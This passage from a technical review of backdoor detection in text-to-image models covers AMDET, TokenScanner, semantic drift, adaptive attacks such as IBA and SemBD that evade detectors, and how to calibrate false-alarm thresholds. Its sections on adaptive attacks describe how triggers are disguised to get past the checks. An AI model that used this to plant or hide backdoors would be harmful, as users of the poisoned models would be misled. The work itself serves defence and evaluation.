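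AMDET inserts one adjustable vector v after the start marker in each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. With each term written as an average, it minimises

L(v) = −A + λD + γC.

A is the similarity among the tokens' output vectors. D is the similarity between the prompt's encoding with v and without it. C compares the suspect encoder with an anchor model, such as the official CLIP, when both receive the prompt with v. The search is for a vector that makes the tokens' output vectors similar and changes the prompt's meaning, but only in the suspect encoder.

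These invented values show what the anchor adds:

| Vector v | A | D | C | L if λ = γ = 0.1 | L if λ = γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts like an ordinary word | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.11 | 1.58 |
| Takes over both encoders | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.95 | −0.82 | −0.05 |
| Takes over only the suspicious encoder | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With small weights, the second vector looks almost as good as the third, even though it is not evidence of tampering. The paper gives both weights as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another, so anyone reimplementing AMDET should check the published code.

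AMDET flags the encoder if v passes three tests on separate prompts:

- In at least 99% of them, the average similarity among the tokens exceeds 0.8.
- In at least 95%, the encoding with v has a negative cosine similarity to the original encoding.
- At least 80% of the curvature values around v are positive.

For the third test, AMDET computes the loss on a grid of points around v, along two directions. At each interior point it calculates two curvature values, which are both positive where the loss surface is bowl-shaped. AMDET repeats the tests during the search and stops the first time v passes all three, so a clean encoder has many chances to cause a false alarm.

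### How well AMDET works

Wang and colleagues tested 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 clean ones that they had fine-tuned on ordinary captions. The triggers were 1 to 15 tokens long. In half of the attacks the trigger led to the encoding of a chosen text, and in the other half to that of a chosen image. The false alarm rates below follow from the published precision and recall, assuming 300 clean encoders per row:

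| Encoder | Target | Recall (%) | False alarms (%) | F1 (%) | Seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text | 91.7 | 13 | 89.4 | 377 |
| CLIP | Image | 90.7 | 13 | 89.2 | 336 |
| LongCLIP | Text | 98.0 | 13 | 92.9 | 221 |
| LongCLIP | Image | 94.7 | 13 | 91.1 | 293 |
| SigLIP | Text | 79.7 | 0 | 88.7 | 386 |
| SigLIP | Image | 78.7 | 0 | 88.1 | 333 |

AMDET's average F1 was 89.9%, and a scan took about five and a half minutes on an RTX 4090. On CLIP, recall stayed above 90% for every trigger length. This consistency is AMDET's main advantage over an exhaustive search, and it is possible because one vector can reproduce the effect of a whole phrase.

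The false alarm rate is less certain than the table suggests. In the ablations, apparently also on CLIP, the default settings had a recall of 97.3% but a precision of 75.7%. If the test set was balanced, this implies false alarms on about 31% of clean encoders. All the clean encoders also had the same kind of fine-tuning, so the results don't measure how often AMDET would flag the more varied models that people share online.

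In the ablations, AMDET detected no backdoored encoders without the anchor. Without the term D, it detected all of them, but the implied false alarm rate was 79%.

Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion only to draw pictures from the recovered vectors, and did not test detection inside an image generator. Their result is still relevant to whole-prompt Rickrolling, which changes only the encoder. But every backdoor they tested replaced the meaning of the whole prompt, so there is no evidence that AMDET can find triggers that only add a style. EvilEdit and BadT2I leave the encoder clean, so AMDET would have no backdoor to find there.

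A defender who has a trusted anchor could use it in place of the downloaded encoder, unless the downloaded encoder has useful training that the anchor lacks. The same applies to TNC-Detox's reference model.

### Triggers in clean models that nobody can type

When Wang and colleagues ran the search on OpenAI's official CLIP, they found vectors that behaved like triggers. With one of these vectors in the prompt, Stable Diffusion generated nearly the same image regardless of the rest of the prompt. They call these vectors natural backdoor features and compare them to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that make a classifier mislabel almost any image.

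Image classifiers have the same problem. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a case in which Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. For another class, the reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane and made the model predict "airplane".

In CLIP, one reason is probably that training uses only the vectors in the token table. The search can also reach vectors between or beyond them, where training did not require the model to behave sensibly. By contrast, Truong and Le expect noise inversion on a clean model to end close to zero, which makes a clean result easier to recognise.

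AMDET's curvature test is meant to filter out the natural features. Wang and colleagues argue that a planted feature lies at a smooth minimum of the loss because the attacker optimised it, while a natural feature need not. This explanation is incomplete because the defender's search also moves v towards a minimum in a clean model, and the attacker trained the encoder's weights around a fixed trigger rather than optimising v. The test may still work because planted features have wider or more regular minima, but the support for that comes from the experiments.

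The recovered vector v might not correspond to any word, even when the backdoor is real. It may be far from every entry in the token table, and the nearest token may not activate the backdoor. If the trigger is a phrase, v reproduces the combined effect of several tokens, and there may be no single token with that effect.

AMDET can therefore detect a backdoor, but it doesn't identify a trigger word that the defender could block. The defender can also find the backdoor's target by putting v into a prompt and looking at the generated images. The encodings produced by v and the true trigger had an average similarity of 83% to 88% for CLIP and LongCLIP, but only about 50% for SigLIP.

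### Scanning an adapter's weights

An adapter is easier to search because its file contains only the changes to the base model. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) measures how strongly those changes respond to each token in the vocabulary, without using gradient search or generating images.

The idea follows from how training changes a weight matrix. Each training example that contains the trigger adds a correction in the direction of the trigger's encoding h̄. If the encodings vary little from prompt to prompt, the total change is approximately

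ΔW ≈ −η (Σᵢ δᵢ) h̄ᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and δᵢ is the error signal from example i. The response to another token with encoding h is then proportional to h̄ᵀh, so it is largest for tokens that resemble the trigger.

For the UNet, TokenScanner scores a token by multiplying the sizes of the changes in its key and value, and taking the median over the layers and four simple prompts. Suppose the trigger is "fashion" and h̄ᵀh is 1 for "fashion", 0.8 for "fashionable" and 0.1 for "bridge". The scores are in the ratio 1 to 0.64 to 0.01. For the text encoder, the score is how far the adapter moves the token's encoding.

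To judge the UNet part of the adapter, TokenScanner divides the sum of the five highest scores by the sum of the twenty highest. The result is 0.25 if all twenty scores are equal, and 50/65, or 0.77, if five tokens score 10 and the next fifteen score 1. For the text encoder, TokenScanner uses the single highest score. It then compares these results with those for harmless adapters and flags roughly the top 10%.

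Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular public ones. TokenScanner caught 96.6% of the backdoored adapters and flagged 11.0% of the public ones. A stricter threshold lowered the false alarm rate to 5.2% and recall to 84.3%. A trigger token was among the top five candidates for 99.4% of the backdoored adapters, although any one token of a trigger phrase counted. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the scan took 0.4 seconds for the UNet alone and 3.4 seconds with the text encoder, excluding model loading time.

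A harmless adapter may also have an activation word that appears throughout its training captions, so a strong response to one word isn't proof of a backdoor. To test whether TokenScanner was merely detecting the training settings, Liu and Zhang trained harmless adapters with the same settings as the backdoored ones. TokenScanner flagged none of the harmless adapters. Liu and Zhang couldn't make this comparison for one attack, which edits an existing adapter directly.

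They also found that most fragments of a trigger, and many words close to it, could activate the backdoor by themselves, so a defender may not need to test pairs or longer phrases. But on newer models, the trigger "pass=9071" raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens, which made detection worse. Comparing the top 1,000 tokens instead of the top five restored it, but a defender would not know in advance to make that change.

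For a full checkpoint, subtracting the official base model's weights gives a similar record of changes. Liu and Zhang used this in an input-level version of their method, which had an average AUC of 99.3% over 15 attack settings, including 99.9% on EvilEdit. These checkpoints are favourable cases if the backdoor is the only change. Recall was lowest, at 69% and 76%, on the two versions of MasqLoRA, an attack that hides a backdoor in an adapter that also has a legitimate concept. Liu and Zhang attribute this to the concept's activation word, which appeared in the harmless prompts and also produced a strong response. On PoisonLoRA, another adapter attack, recall was 100% even though the harmless prompts also included an activation word. Liu and Zhang tested the full vocabulary scan only on adapters.

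*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, which searches for whole prompts instead of single tokens. SCOPE first evolves prompts that align with the strongest directions in the adapter's weights. It then generates images from a shortlist of these prompts, with and without the adapter, and looks for consistent images that the base model would not produce.

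SCOPE looks for the main concept that an adapter's creator trained it to generate. This would help a sharing site find undisclosed explicit content. But if an attacker hides a backdoor in a working style adapter, the main concept could well be the advertised style, and SCOPE might return that.

### Looking for damage in harmless prompts

A poisoned encoder may also be detectable without its trigger. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) tested a Rickrolling model whose trigger makes pictures black and white. Given the trigger-free prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", the model produced a colour picture, because planting the backdoor had damaged the encoder's handling of the target style.

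Chen and Zhu measure the damage as semantic drift:

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_suspect(x)).

Here f_clean(x) and f_suspect(x) are the two encoders' vectors for the same harmless prompt x. For a black-and-white target style, 120 prompts related to the style drifted 9.4 times as much on average as 120 neutral prompts. The ratio was 3.2 for a blurry style and only 1.5 when the target was a dog.

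They attribute this to the attacker's two training goals, which are to move triggered prompts towards the target and to keep harmless prompts where they were. The target's encoding moves little, but the region around it is distorted to fit the triggered prompts.

Ordinary quality tests can miss such local damage. If one test prompt in a hundred asks for a black-and-white picture and its text-image match score falls by 0.10, the average falls by only 0.001. In Chen and Zhu's tests, the score fell significantly for black-and-white prompts relative to neutral prompts, but there was no significant difference for dog prompts (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu report severe failures among the worst dog prompts, but the evidence is weak. At the 5th percentile, the score fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the 1st percentile the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

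To use drift as a detector, a defender could measure it for hundreds of styles and objects and look for one that stands out. Chen and Zhu did not test this. They already knew the target when they chose the prompts, and they give no threshold or false alarm rate. An encoder fine-tuned on black-and-white photographs without malicious intent might drift in the same place. Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning used only general prompts, so it doesn't rule this out.

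The signal also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. A textual-inversion attack, which does not change the encoder's weights, had almost no effect on harmless prompts. Chen and Zhu did not study poisoned UNets. They argue that erasing the trigger would not remove any drift it had caused, because the edit changes how the encoder handles the trigger but not the region around the target. They did not measure a repaired encoder.

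## How the checks hold up against attackers who know them

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the detector works and weakens the signal it measures. Most attacks in the earlier tests were not designed to evade a particular detector. Weakening the signal often has a drawback for the attacker, such as a lower success rate, and an attack that evades detection but rarely works is a small threat.

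### IBA: a trigger made of sentence structure

*Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *Trigger without Trace*, introduced the Invisible Backdoor Attack (IBA). The same four people built T2IShield and DAA, so they knew T2IShield thoroughly. IBA's trigger is a rare sequence of parts of speech. For example, "His dog in the yard barked at man" has the required structure, so a backdoored model generates an image of the Eiffel Tower at night.

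IBA weakens the signals that T2IShield and UFID rely on. It makes the attention maps of triggered prompts look ordinary, which removes the assimilation that T2IShield measures. It also makes the backdoor sensitive to wording, so that adding, deleting or moving a word usually switches it off, which removes the similarity between pictures that UFID checks for.

The test used four backdoored models with 100 triggered prompts each. The attack, IBA, succeeded in 97.5% of cases. FTT caught 3% of the triggered prompts, UFID 0.75% and CDA 0.5%. The same table has an unexplained row for the clean model, with 9.6% for FTT, 15.4% for UFID and 6.3% for CDA. These are probably false alarm rates, in which case all three detectors flagged harmless prompts more often than triggered ones. An appendix gives UFID's detection rate as 14.5% instead of 0.75%, which is still below its 15.4% for the clean model.

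When Zhang and colleagues left out the part of IBA that disguises the attention maps, FTT caught nearly every triggered prompt. When they left out the part that makes the attack sensitive to wording, UFID caught all of them. The attack success rate was close to 100% in both cases, so the disguises lowered it by only two or three points. Ordinary pictures got slightly worse, with an FID of 20.8 compared with 19.1 for the clean model. After 500 steps of further training on harmless captions, the backdoor still worked 85.5% of the time.

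EvilEdit was almost as hard to detect in the same test, even though it wasn't designed to evade detection. FTT and UFID each caught 4% of its prompts, and CDA caught 1%. But EvilEdit changes only one object, whereas IBA can change the whole image without leaving either of the traces these detectors rely on.

If a backdoor is sensitive to wording, UFID may even rate a triggered prompt as safer than a harmless one. The phrase UFID adds to the prompt changes the sentence structure, which can turn the backdoor off. The original prompt then produces the Eiffel Tower, while its variations produce dogs. Suppose the tower has a similarity of 0.30 with each of two dog pictures, and the dogs have a similarity of 0.60 with each other. The density is 0.40, lower than the 0.55 of the harmless boat prompt in the earlier example.

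This sensitivity also limits the attacker, because few users will write a sentence with exactly the right structure by accident. IBA therefore suits an attacker who types the prompts, or controls a tool that rewrites them, better than one who relies on ordinary users to activate the backdoor.

### A failed threshold and a good score

Wang and colleagues retested the older detectors on IBA when they introduced DAA, and *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* did so again when it introduced SET. The three sets of results look hard to reconcile (all figures in per cent):

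| Detector | Triggered prompts caught, Zhang and colleagues | F1 / AUC, Wang and colleagues | AUROC / accuracy, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 3.0 | 0.71 / 94.12 | 40.9 / 40.1 |
| CDA | 0.5 | 0.0 / 81.5 | 5.5 / 49.2 |
| UFID | 0.75 | 0.0 / 65.6 | 13.7 / 50.0 |
| DAA-I | – | 56.7 / 95.1 | 72.1 / 46.8 |
| DAA-S | – | 66.7 / 97.5 | 78.3 / 48.6 |
| NaviT2I | – | – | 54.9 / 52.1 |
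| SET | – | – | 92.9 / 64.9 |

FTT has an F1 of 0.71% and an AUC of 94.12% on the same prompts. On a balanced test set, an F1 that low means FTT caught less than 1% of the triggered prompts, whatever its false alarm rate. The AUC shows that FTT's score still separated triggered prompts from clean ones well, even though the old threshold of 2.5 did not.

The AUC does not reveal on which side of the harmless prompts the triggered ones lay. FTT flags only low scores. These invented scores show two ways in which it could catch nothing:

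| Case | Harmless scores | Triggered scores | Flagged below 2.5 | AUC if low is suspicious | AUC if high is suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 3.6, 3.8, 4.0 | 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 | None | 100% | 0% |
| Reversed | 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 | 3.6, 3.8, 4.0 | None | 0% | 100% |

In the shifted case, the defender only needs a better threshold, such as 3.4, which they could find by running harmless prompts through the same model. In the reversed case, a threshold of 3.4 flags every harmless prompt and no triggered one. The defender would have to flag unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones, which would cause more false alarms.

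The DAA paper does not say which of these happened, but other evidence points towards a reversal. In the original IBA test, FTT apparently flagged triggered prompts less often than harmless ones. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, all three older detectors scored below 50% on IBA, so they ranked harmless prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing CDA's score would change its result from 5.5% to 94.5%. No AUC in the DAA paper's main comparison is below 50%, even for detectors that were close to guessing, as would happen if the evaluation had always used the more favourable direction. This evidence is circumstantial, and a reversal in one set of prompts need not occur in another.

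If the evaluators did choose the score's direction after seeing the labels, the AUC of 94.12% overstates how well FTT would work for a defender, because someone with no triggered prompts cannot know that the direction has changed.

### How DAA and SET did on IBA

In its own paper, DAA-S had the best AUC on IBA, 97.5%, but its F1 was only 66.7%. On a balanced set, these figures mean that DAA-S either caught about half of the triggered prompts with few false alarms or flagged nearly everything. DAA-I's figures fit only the first case, with about four in ten triggered prompts caught. Both methods' thresholds were probably too strict for IBA. With a stronger link between the attention maps in DAA-S, its F1 on IBA rose to 80.3% while the AUC barely changed.

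IBA disguises averaged attention maps, while DAA tracks how the maps change over time, so IBA was not an adaptive attack on DAA. Wang and colleagues also used four of their six IBA models to choose DAA's settings. The result shows that hiding one attention signal can leave another intact, but it does not show that the second is hard to hide.

In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, SET had an AUROC of 92.9% on IBA, compared with 78.3% for DAA-S. But SET's accuracy was only 64.9%. With equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts, that means its detection rate was only 30 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate. As with EvilEdit, SET's scores ranked the prompts better than its learned boundary separated them.

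SET's score on IBA may also partly reflect unusual grammar rather than the backdoor. The DAA test compared sentences that had the trigger structure with harmless versions of the same sentences, so "The child at table drew on big paper" became "The child drew on big paper at table". The SET paper's description of its prompt selection doesn't mention IBA. If the harmless prompts were ordinary captions, the difference in grammar could account for part of the score. Running the triggered sentences through a clean model would settle this, because any response caused by grammar alone should appear there too.

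NaviT2I's 54.9% is close to guessing. One possible reason is that masking almost any word disturbs the structure, so no word stands out. Suppose six words have V values of 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4. All are large, but the highest divided by the mean of the lowest four is only 1.14, well below the threshold of 1.76 in the earlier example.

### The developers' own adaptive tests

DAA looks for unusual attention at the EOS token, so Wang and colleagues tested it against a version of EvilEdit that leaves that token unaltered. This change lowered DAA-S's AUC from 85.95% to 82.83% and DAA-I's from 78.55% to 74.25%. It weakened the attack more, cutting its success rate from 80% to 56%, while the quality of ordinary pictures hardly changed. The AUCs include only the prompts on which the attack worked, so failed attacks did not lower them.

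DAA-S's AUC fell by less than the difference between its scores in two tests of the ordinary EvilEdit attack in the same paper (85.95% and 80.19%), so it is hard to say how much the disguise helped. An attacker needs the backdoor to work and the detector to miss it, so the share of missed prompts would have to rise by a factor of 80/56, or about 1.43, to make up for the lower success rate (for example, from 30% to 43%). We can't tell from the AUC whether it did. A success rate of 56% would also matter less to an attacker who can try several prompts than to one who has a single chance.

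For NaviT2I, Zhai and colleagues considered triggers that do not depend on a single token. They built three kinds of trigger with the BadT2I attack (figures in per cent):

| Trigger | Attack success | Backdoor activates on harmless prompts | NaviT2I's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 97.8 | 0 | 97.0 |
| Whole sentence | 100 | 7.0 | 89.7 |
| Biblical writing style | 28.5 | 16.3 | Not measured |

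The sentence trigger weakens the signal from each token and lowers NaviT2I's AUC by about seven points. But the backdoor also sometimes activates without its trigger, which could lead users to discover it. The style trigger has no characteristic word, but it worked so rarely that Zhai and colleagues did not count the attack as successful. Its failure is not evidence that NaviT2I would detect a style trigger that worked.

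The NaviT2I paper did not test syntactic triggers, because suitable sentences are rare in image-caption datasets. It also suggested that the image network might be bad at recognising syntactic features. IBA avoids relying on the image network to recognise syntax by changing the text encoder, where a syntactic trigger can work almost every time. The later score of 54.9% on IBA is therefore for a kind of trigger that the NaviT2I paper had not tested.

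Zhai and colleagues also tested NaviT2I against an attack trained to keep the activation differences it measures small. They state that the detector "remains effective", but in the main text they report neither a score nor what the attacker has to give up. This is the most relevant of the NaviT2I tests because the attack targets the signal itself instead of relying on a trigger that might happen to weaken it.

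SET has no comparable test. The introduction to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* claims strong results in "adaptive settings", but the experiments in the April 2026 version include no attack designed to evade SET. The closest is IBA, which was designed to evade T2IShield and UFID. A direct test would use a backdoor whose triggered prompts have the same average sensitivity to scaling as harmless prompts, a case that SET's theorem does not cover. The paper does not report how difficult such a backdoor would be to make, or how much less often the attack would succeed.

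### What a convincing test would need

IBA is the strongest of these tests against the older detectors. Its designers had also developed T2IShield, and they deliberately changed the attention signal it relies on. The attack remained effective, and since they were defeating their own detector, their interest in the result gives readers little reason to doubt them. They also tested the attack against three detectors at once, though two of these, FTT and CDA, both rely on the similarity of attention maps.

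Results are harder to interpret when the detector still works after the attack. The DAA test makes one change to EvilEdit and measures the result, but doesn't search for a backdoor that lowers DAA's final score. The attack on NaviT2I's activation differences goes further, but those differences are only part of NaviT2I's score, which also divides by the change in the text and compares each word with the others. Neither attack had to evade a second detector at the same time.

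Sui and colleagues set a better example by testing DisDet, their check for tampered starting noise, against a trigger trained to evade the measure it uses. The trigger evaded DisDet and the backdoor still worked very well, a failure that could not have been predicted from DisDet's perfect score on existing attacks.

A strong test would give the attacker the complete detector, including its threshold, and let them optimise the attack against its final decision. The attacker should also be able to change the trigger and the part of the model that holds the backdoor, since a detector may catch one version of an attack and miss another. The results should include how often the backdoor works and how often it activates by accident, so that a broken attack is not counted as a success for the defence. Ideally, the test would be run by people who gain nothing from the detector's success.

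The test should also report how many working attacks get through at a fixed false alarm rate, because AUC can fall only slightly even when the detector misses every attack. Suppose every triggered prompt scores as more suspicious than 90% of harmless prompts and less suspicious than the other 10%. The AUC is 90%, but a defender who accepts only 5% false alarms must set the threshold above all the triggered prompts and will catch none of them. An attacker only has to keep triggered prompts below the threshold, even if they still look more suspicious than most harmless prompts.

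Testing several detectors together matters because the attacker may not know which one the defender runs. The IBA results suggest that DAA might still detect a backdoor that evades T2IShield. Evading both could be harder for the attacker, or a single change could weaken both signals. Testing each detector separately doesn't show which is true.

### Triggers made of meaning

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* presents SemBD, an independent attack from 2026 that relies even less on fixed words. Its trigger is a region of meaning, so differently worded prompts can all activate the backdoor if the model represents their meanings within that region. SemBD is meant to survive rewording, unlike IBA, which depends on how a sentence is built and can fail when a user moves one word.

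SemBD spreads its influence on cross-attention over the prompt, so no token has to dominate the others. This weakens the signal that detectors get from a single suspicious word. The SemBD paper describes T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I as "substantially less effective" against backdoors of this kind, which makes it an independent challenge to NaviT2I as well as to the older detectors. The paper passed peer review for the machine learning conference ICML and is listed in its 2026 programme.

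An attacker probably gives up some control if a range of descriptions activates the backdoor, because an ordinary user may express the same meaning by chance and see the target. This could be useful to an attacker who wants to reach ordinary users, but it also makes accidental discovery more likely. A narrower range would reduce that risk but leave fewer wordings that work.

Semantic triggers also pose a problem for defences that rewrite prompts, such as PEPPER. If the rewrite stays close to the original meaning, it may still activate the backdoor, but if it strays further, the user may not get the picture they requested. PEPPER's results come from word and character triggers, so they do not show how much the meaning would have to change to avoid a semantic trigger.

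*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another attack, whose trigger combines synonyms with a changed sentence structure. Simple defences tend to treat these separately, and replacing one word may leave the structure intact. The poisoned training pictures still match their captions, so checking the training data for mismatches is less likely to expose them. The paper reports high attack success and little damage to the model's normal performance.

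No independent attack aimed specifically at DAA or SET has come to light, though one may well exist. Newer detectors can also look strong because of the attacks their developers choose to test. In September 2026, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* tested NDDL mainly on triggers made of particular characters, words or phrases, including a fixed sentence. It included neither IBA nor SemBD, so NDDL's high scores are little evidence that it can detect triggers made of grammar or meaning.

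## Comparing false alarms, prior knowledge and cost

A check with a high AUC can still be useless to a defender who cannot set its threshold or whose users send thousands of harmless prompts for every triggered one. The table shows what the main checks need, which triggers they have detected reasonably well in tests, and how much time they add. The times come from different graphics cards.

| Check | Access | Clean prompts | Labelled triggered prompts | Triggers covered | Added time |
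|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT, CDA | Attention maps | 3,000 | 3,000 | Words and characters that replace the whole image | Under 0.04 s, after a full generation |
| DAA-I, DAA-S | Attention maps | Thousands | Thousands | As above, plus phrases and sentence structure in part | 0.32 s, 0.41 s |
| NaviT2I | Layer outputs | A limited set | None | Characters, words and phrases | 7–14% of a generation |
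| SET | Attention layers | 1,000 | None | Characters and words; phrases and sentence structure in part | About 60% of a generation (estimate) |
| GrainPS | Keys and values | 10 to 1,000 | None | Characters, words and short phrases that change an object or the whole image | No image needed |
| TNC-Detect | Log of predicted noise | 500 | None | Characters, words and fixed sentences; phrases in part | No extra denoising steps |
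| UFID | Images | 20 or more | None | Triggers that replace the whole image | 47 s with 15 pictures |
| AMDET | Text encoder and a trusted one | 4,000 | None | Encoder triggers that replace the whole prompt | About 5.5 minutes per encoder |
| TokenScanner | Adapter file | 4, plus harmless adapters | None | Words in an adapter | Up to 3.4 s per adapter |
| PureDiffusion | Weights | None, but needs clean models | None | Patterns in the starting noise | About 40 s per model |

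### Checks that have seen the attack family

FTT, CDA and DAA depend on examples of known attacks, because Wang and colleagues fitted them on triggered prompts. A defender can run these detectors without knowing the trigger, but the published scores are for attack families also used to fit them.

DAA-S did well on other attacks, as measured by AUC, when its settings came from Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion alone, so the choice of denoising steps carries over. AUC does not depend on the detection threshold, however, so the threshold might not carry over.

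In another experiment with DAA-S, Wang and colleagues replaced the Frobenius norm with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images. On BadT2I, the change improved the method's ranking of prompts, raising AUC from 61.3% to 71.2%, but worsened its classification of them, lowering F1 from 60.5% to 39.6%.

NaviT2I, SET, GrainPS, TNC-Detect and UFID set their thresholds using only harmless prompts, so a defender can adjust the thresholds to the model under inspection. The methods still depend on known attacks, because their developers used triggered prompts to decide which settings worked. A defender with only harmless prompts can measure false alarms but not missed triggers.

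### Running times

Wang and colleagues timed five detectors on one RTX 4090, averaging over 100 prompts:

| Check | Pictures × denoising steps | Detector's own calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 1 × 50 | 0.09 ms | 3.18 s |
| CDA | 1 × 50 | 12.59 ms | 3.21 s |
| UFID | 15 × 50 | 101.70 ms | 47.22 s |
| DAA-I | 1 × 5 | 0.27 ms | 0.32 s |
| DAA-S | 1 × 6 | 39.06 ms | 0.41 s |

DAA looks about eight to ten times as fast as FTT and CDA because their totals include a full image generation, whereas DAA finishes after five or six steps.

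The difference is smaller for a service, because it has to generate a picture for every prompt that passes, and the steps DAA examines can be the start of that picture. The detector then adds only the time for its own calculation to a passed prompt, which is at most 39 milliseconds for any of the four attention-based detectors. DAA saves about 2.8 seconds on each prompt it rejects. If a service rejects one prompt in ten, the average saving is 0.28 seconds per prompt.

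UFID needs much more computation because it generates most of its pictures only for the check. With the five pictures Guan and colleagues describe, it would take about 16 seconds on the same card.

Zhai and colleagues put NaviT2I's running time at 7% to 14% of the time needed to generate an image, which would be 0.2 to 0.45 seconds here. The running time grows with the number of content words, so a prompt with 40 of them needs 41 passes, or 82% of a 50-step generation.

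The settings in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* allow a similar estimate for SET. It makes one normal run and five scaled runs, each with five steps, for a total of 30 passes. These would take about 1.9 seconds at the RTX 4090 speed given above. The normal run can continue into the finished picture, so a prompt that SET accepts needs 25 extra passes. Collecting the responses to 1,000 harmless prompts would take about half an hour for each new checkpoint.

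Dealing with an alarm can take longer than raising it. Wang and colleagues needed 39 seconds on average to locate a trigger with T2IShield's binary search, and another 63 seconds to edit it out with ReFACT or 5 seconds with UCE. They used an older RTX 3080, which took 14 seconds to generate one picture. A defender repairs the model once per trigger but has to run the search for every alarm, so false alarms can account for most of the search time.

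### When almost every alarm is false

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of IBA, FTT flagged 9.64% of prompts on an unmodified model, which is presumably its false alarm rate.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, one of which contains a trigger, and FTT catches 90% of triggered prompts. FTT will raise about 964 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so only about one alarm in 1,070 is real.

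In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of prompts that contain a trigger, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate. With the same π and r, lower false alarm rates give these results:

| False alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 prompts | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.64% | 964 | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
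| 0.1% | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.9 | 47% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.009%, or about one harmless prompt in 11,000. If the trigger were an ordinary word that appeared in one prompt in 100, a rate of 0.9% would be enough.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person has to examine each flagged prompt, 0.1% is a reasonable upper limit, or about ten cases per 10,000 prompts. If the service runs T2IShield's search, processing 964 false alarms would take about 10.5 hours on the RTX 3080, on top of the 39 hours needed to generate the 10,000 pictures. At a rate of 0.1%, the search would take under seven minutes. If the service only rewrites flagged prompts with a tool such as PEPPER, it might tolerate a rate of several per cent, because a user with a harmless prompt still gets a similar picture.

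These calculations assume that the model has a backdoor. If it doesn't, every alarm is false. A defender who mainly wants to know whether the model has a backdoor needs only one confirmed trigger, so they can use a strict threshold and accept low recall. If ten triggered prompts arrive and the detector catches each with a probability of 50%, the chance of catching at least one is 99.9%, assuming the misses are independent. In practice, a detector that misses a trigger in one prompt may well miss it in the others.

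Balanced test sets hide how much false alarms reduce precision when triggered prompts are rare. On a balanced set, precision is r / (r + f), where r is recall and f is the false alarm rate, so a false alarm rate of a few per cent hardly affects it. The highest precision that Wang and colleagues report for CDA on any single trigger is 98.9%, with a recall of 87%. On a balanced set, this implies a false alarm rate of about 1%. At the same recall and false alarm rate, precision would be 0.9% if one prompt in 10,000 were triggered.

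The evidence for even that 1% false alarm rate is weak. The published figures for this trigger match 87 correct detections and one false alarm, which suggests a test of about 100 triggered and 100 harmless prompts. A detector with an actual false alarm rate of 3% would produce at most one false alarm in about a fifth of such tests.

Larger tests have a similar limit. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* reports that SET reached 99.3% accuracy on BadT2I, using 1,000 prompts. It made seven mistakes, so it flagged at most seven of the 500 harmless prompts, or 1.4%. Even if it had flagged none, the test could show only that the false alarm rate was probably below 0.6%.

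### Setting a threshold on the defender's own model and prompts

Wang and colleagues' tests of UFID illustrate how a threshold can fail when the calibration prompts differ from those in use. They set the threshold at 0.776, using 3,000 prompts from DiffusionDB. Against VillanDiffusion, UFID ranked the prompts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.4%, but its F1 was only 65.7%, slightly worse than flagging every prompt. If the test prompts described faces, like the captions used to train the VillanDiffusion models, the threshold set on DiffusionDB's more varied prompts would have flagged many harmless ones.

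A defender can avoid much of this by calibrating a detector as follows:

1. Collect harmless prompts like those the model will receive, preferably from the service's own records. Keep half of them for a final test.
2. Run the other half through the suspect model, with the guidance scale, number of steps and image size that the service will use.
3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold to match. With 1,000 prompts and a rate of 0.1%, the threshold lies just below the most suspicious score.
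4. Look at the prompts with the most suspicious scores and at their pictures, in case one of them contains a trigger.
5. Measure the false alarm rate on the prompts kept for the final test.
6. Plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and measure how many of its triggered prompts the detector catches at that threshold.

In step 3, a small sample gives only a rough threshold. If the threshold is the most extreme of 1,000 harmless scores, the false alarm rate on new prompts will average about 0.1% but has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 0.3%. Estimating the threshold from a mean and standard deviation needs fewer prompts, but the result can be badly wrong if extreme scores are more common than in a normal distribution. NaviT2I's multiplier of 1.2 would need to rise to about 3.1 to give a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and the method would then miss more triggers.

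Step 4 is necessary because real users' prompts may already include the trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains it, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one triggered prompt. The defender would then set the threshold based on that prompt, and similar prompts would pass.

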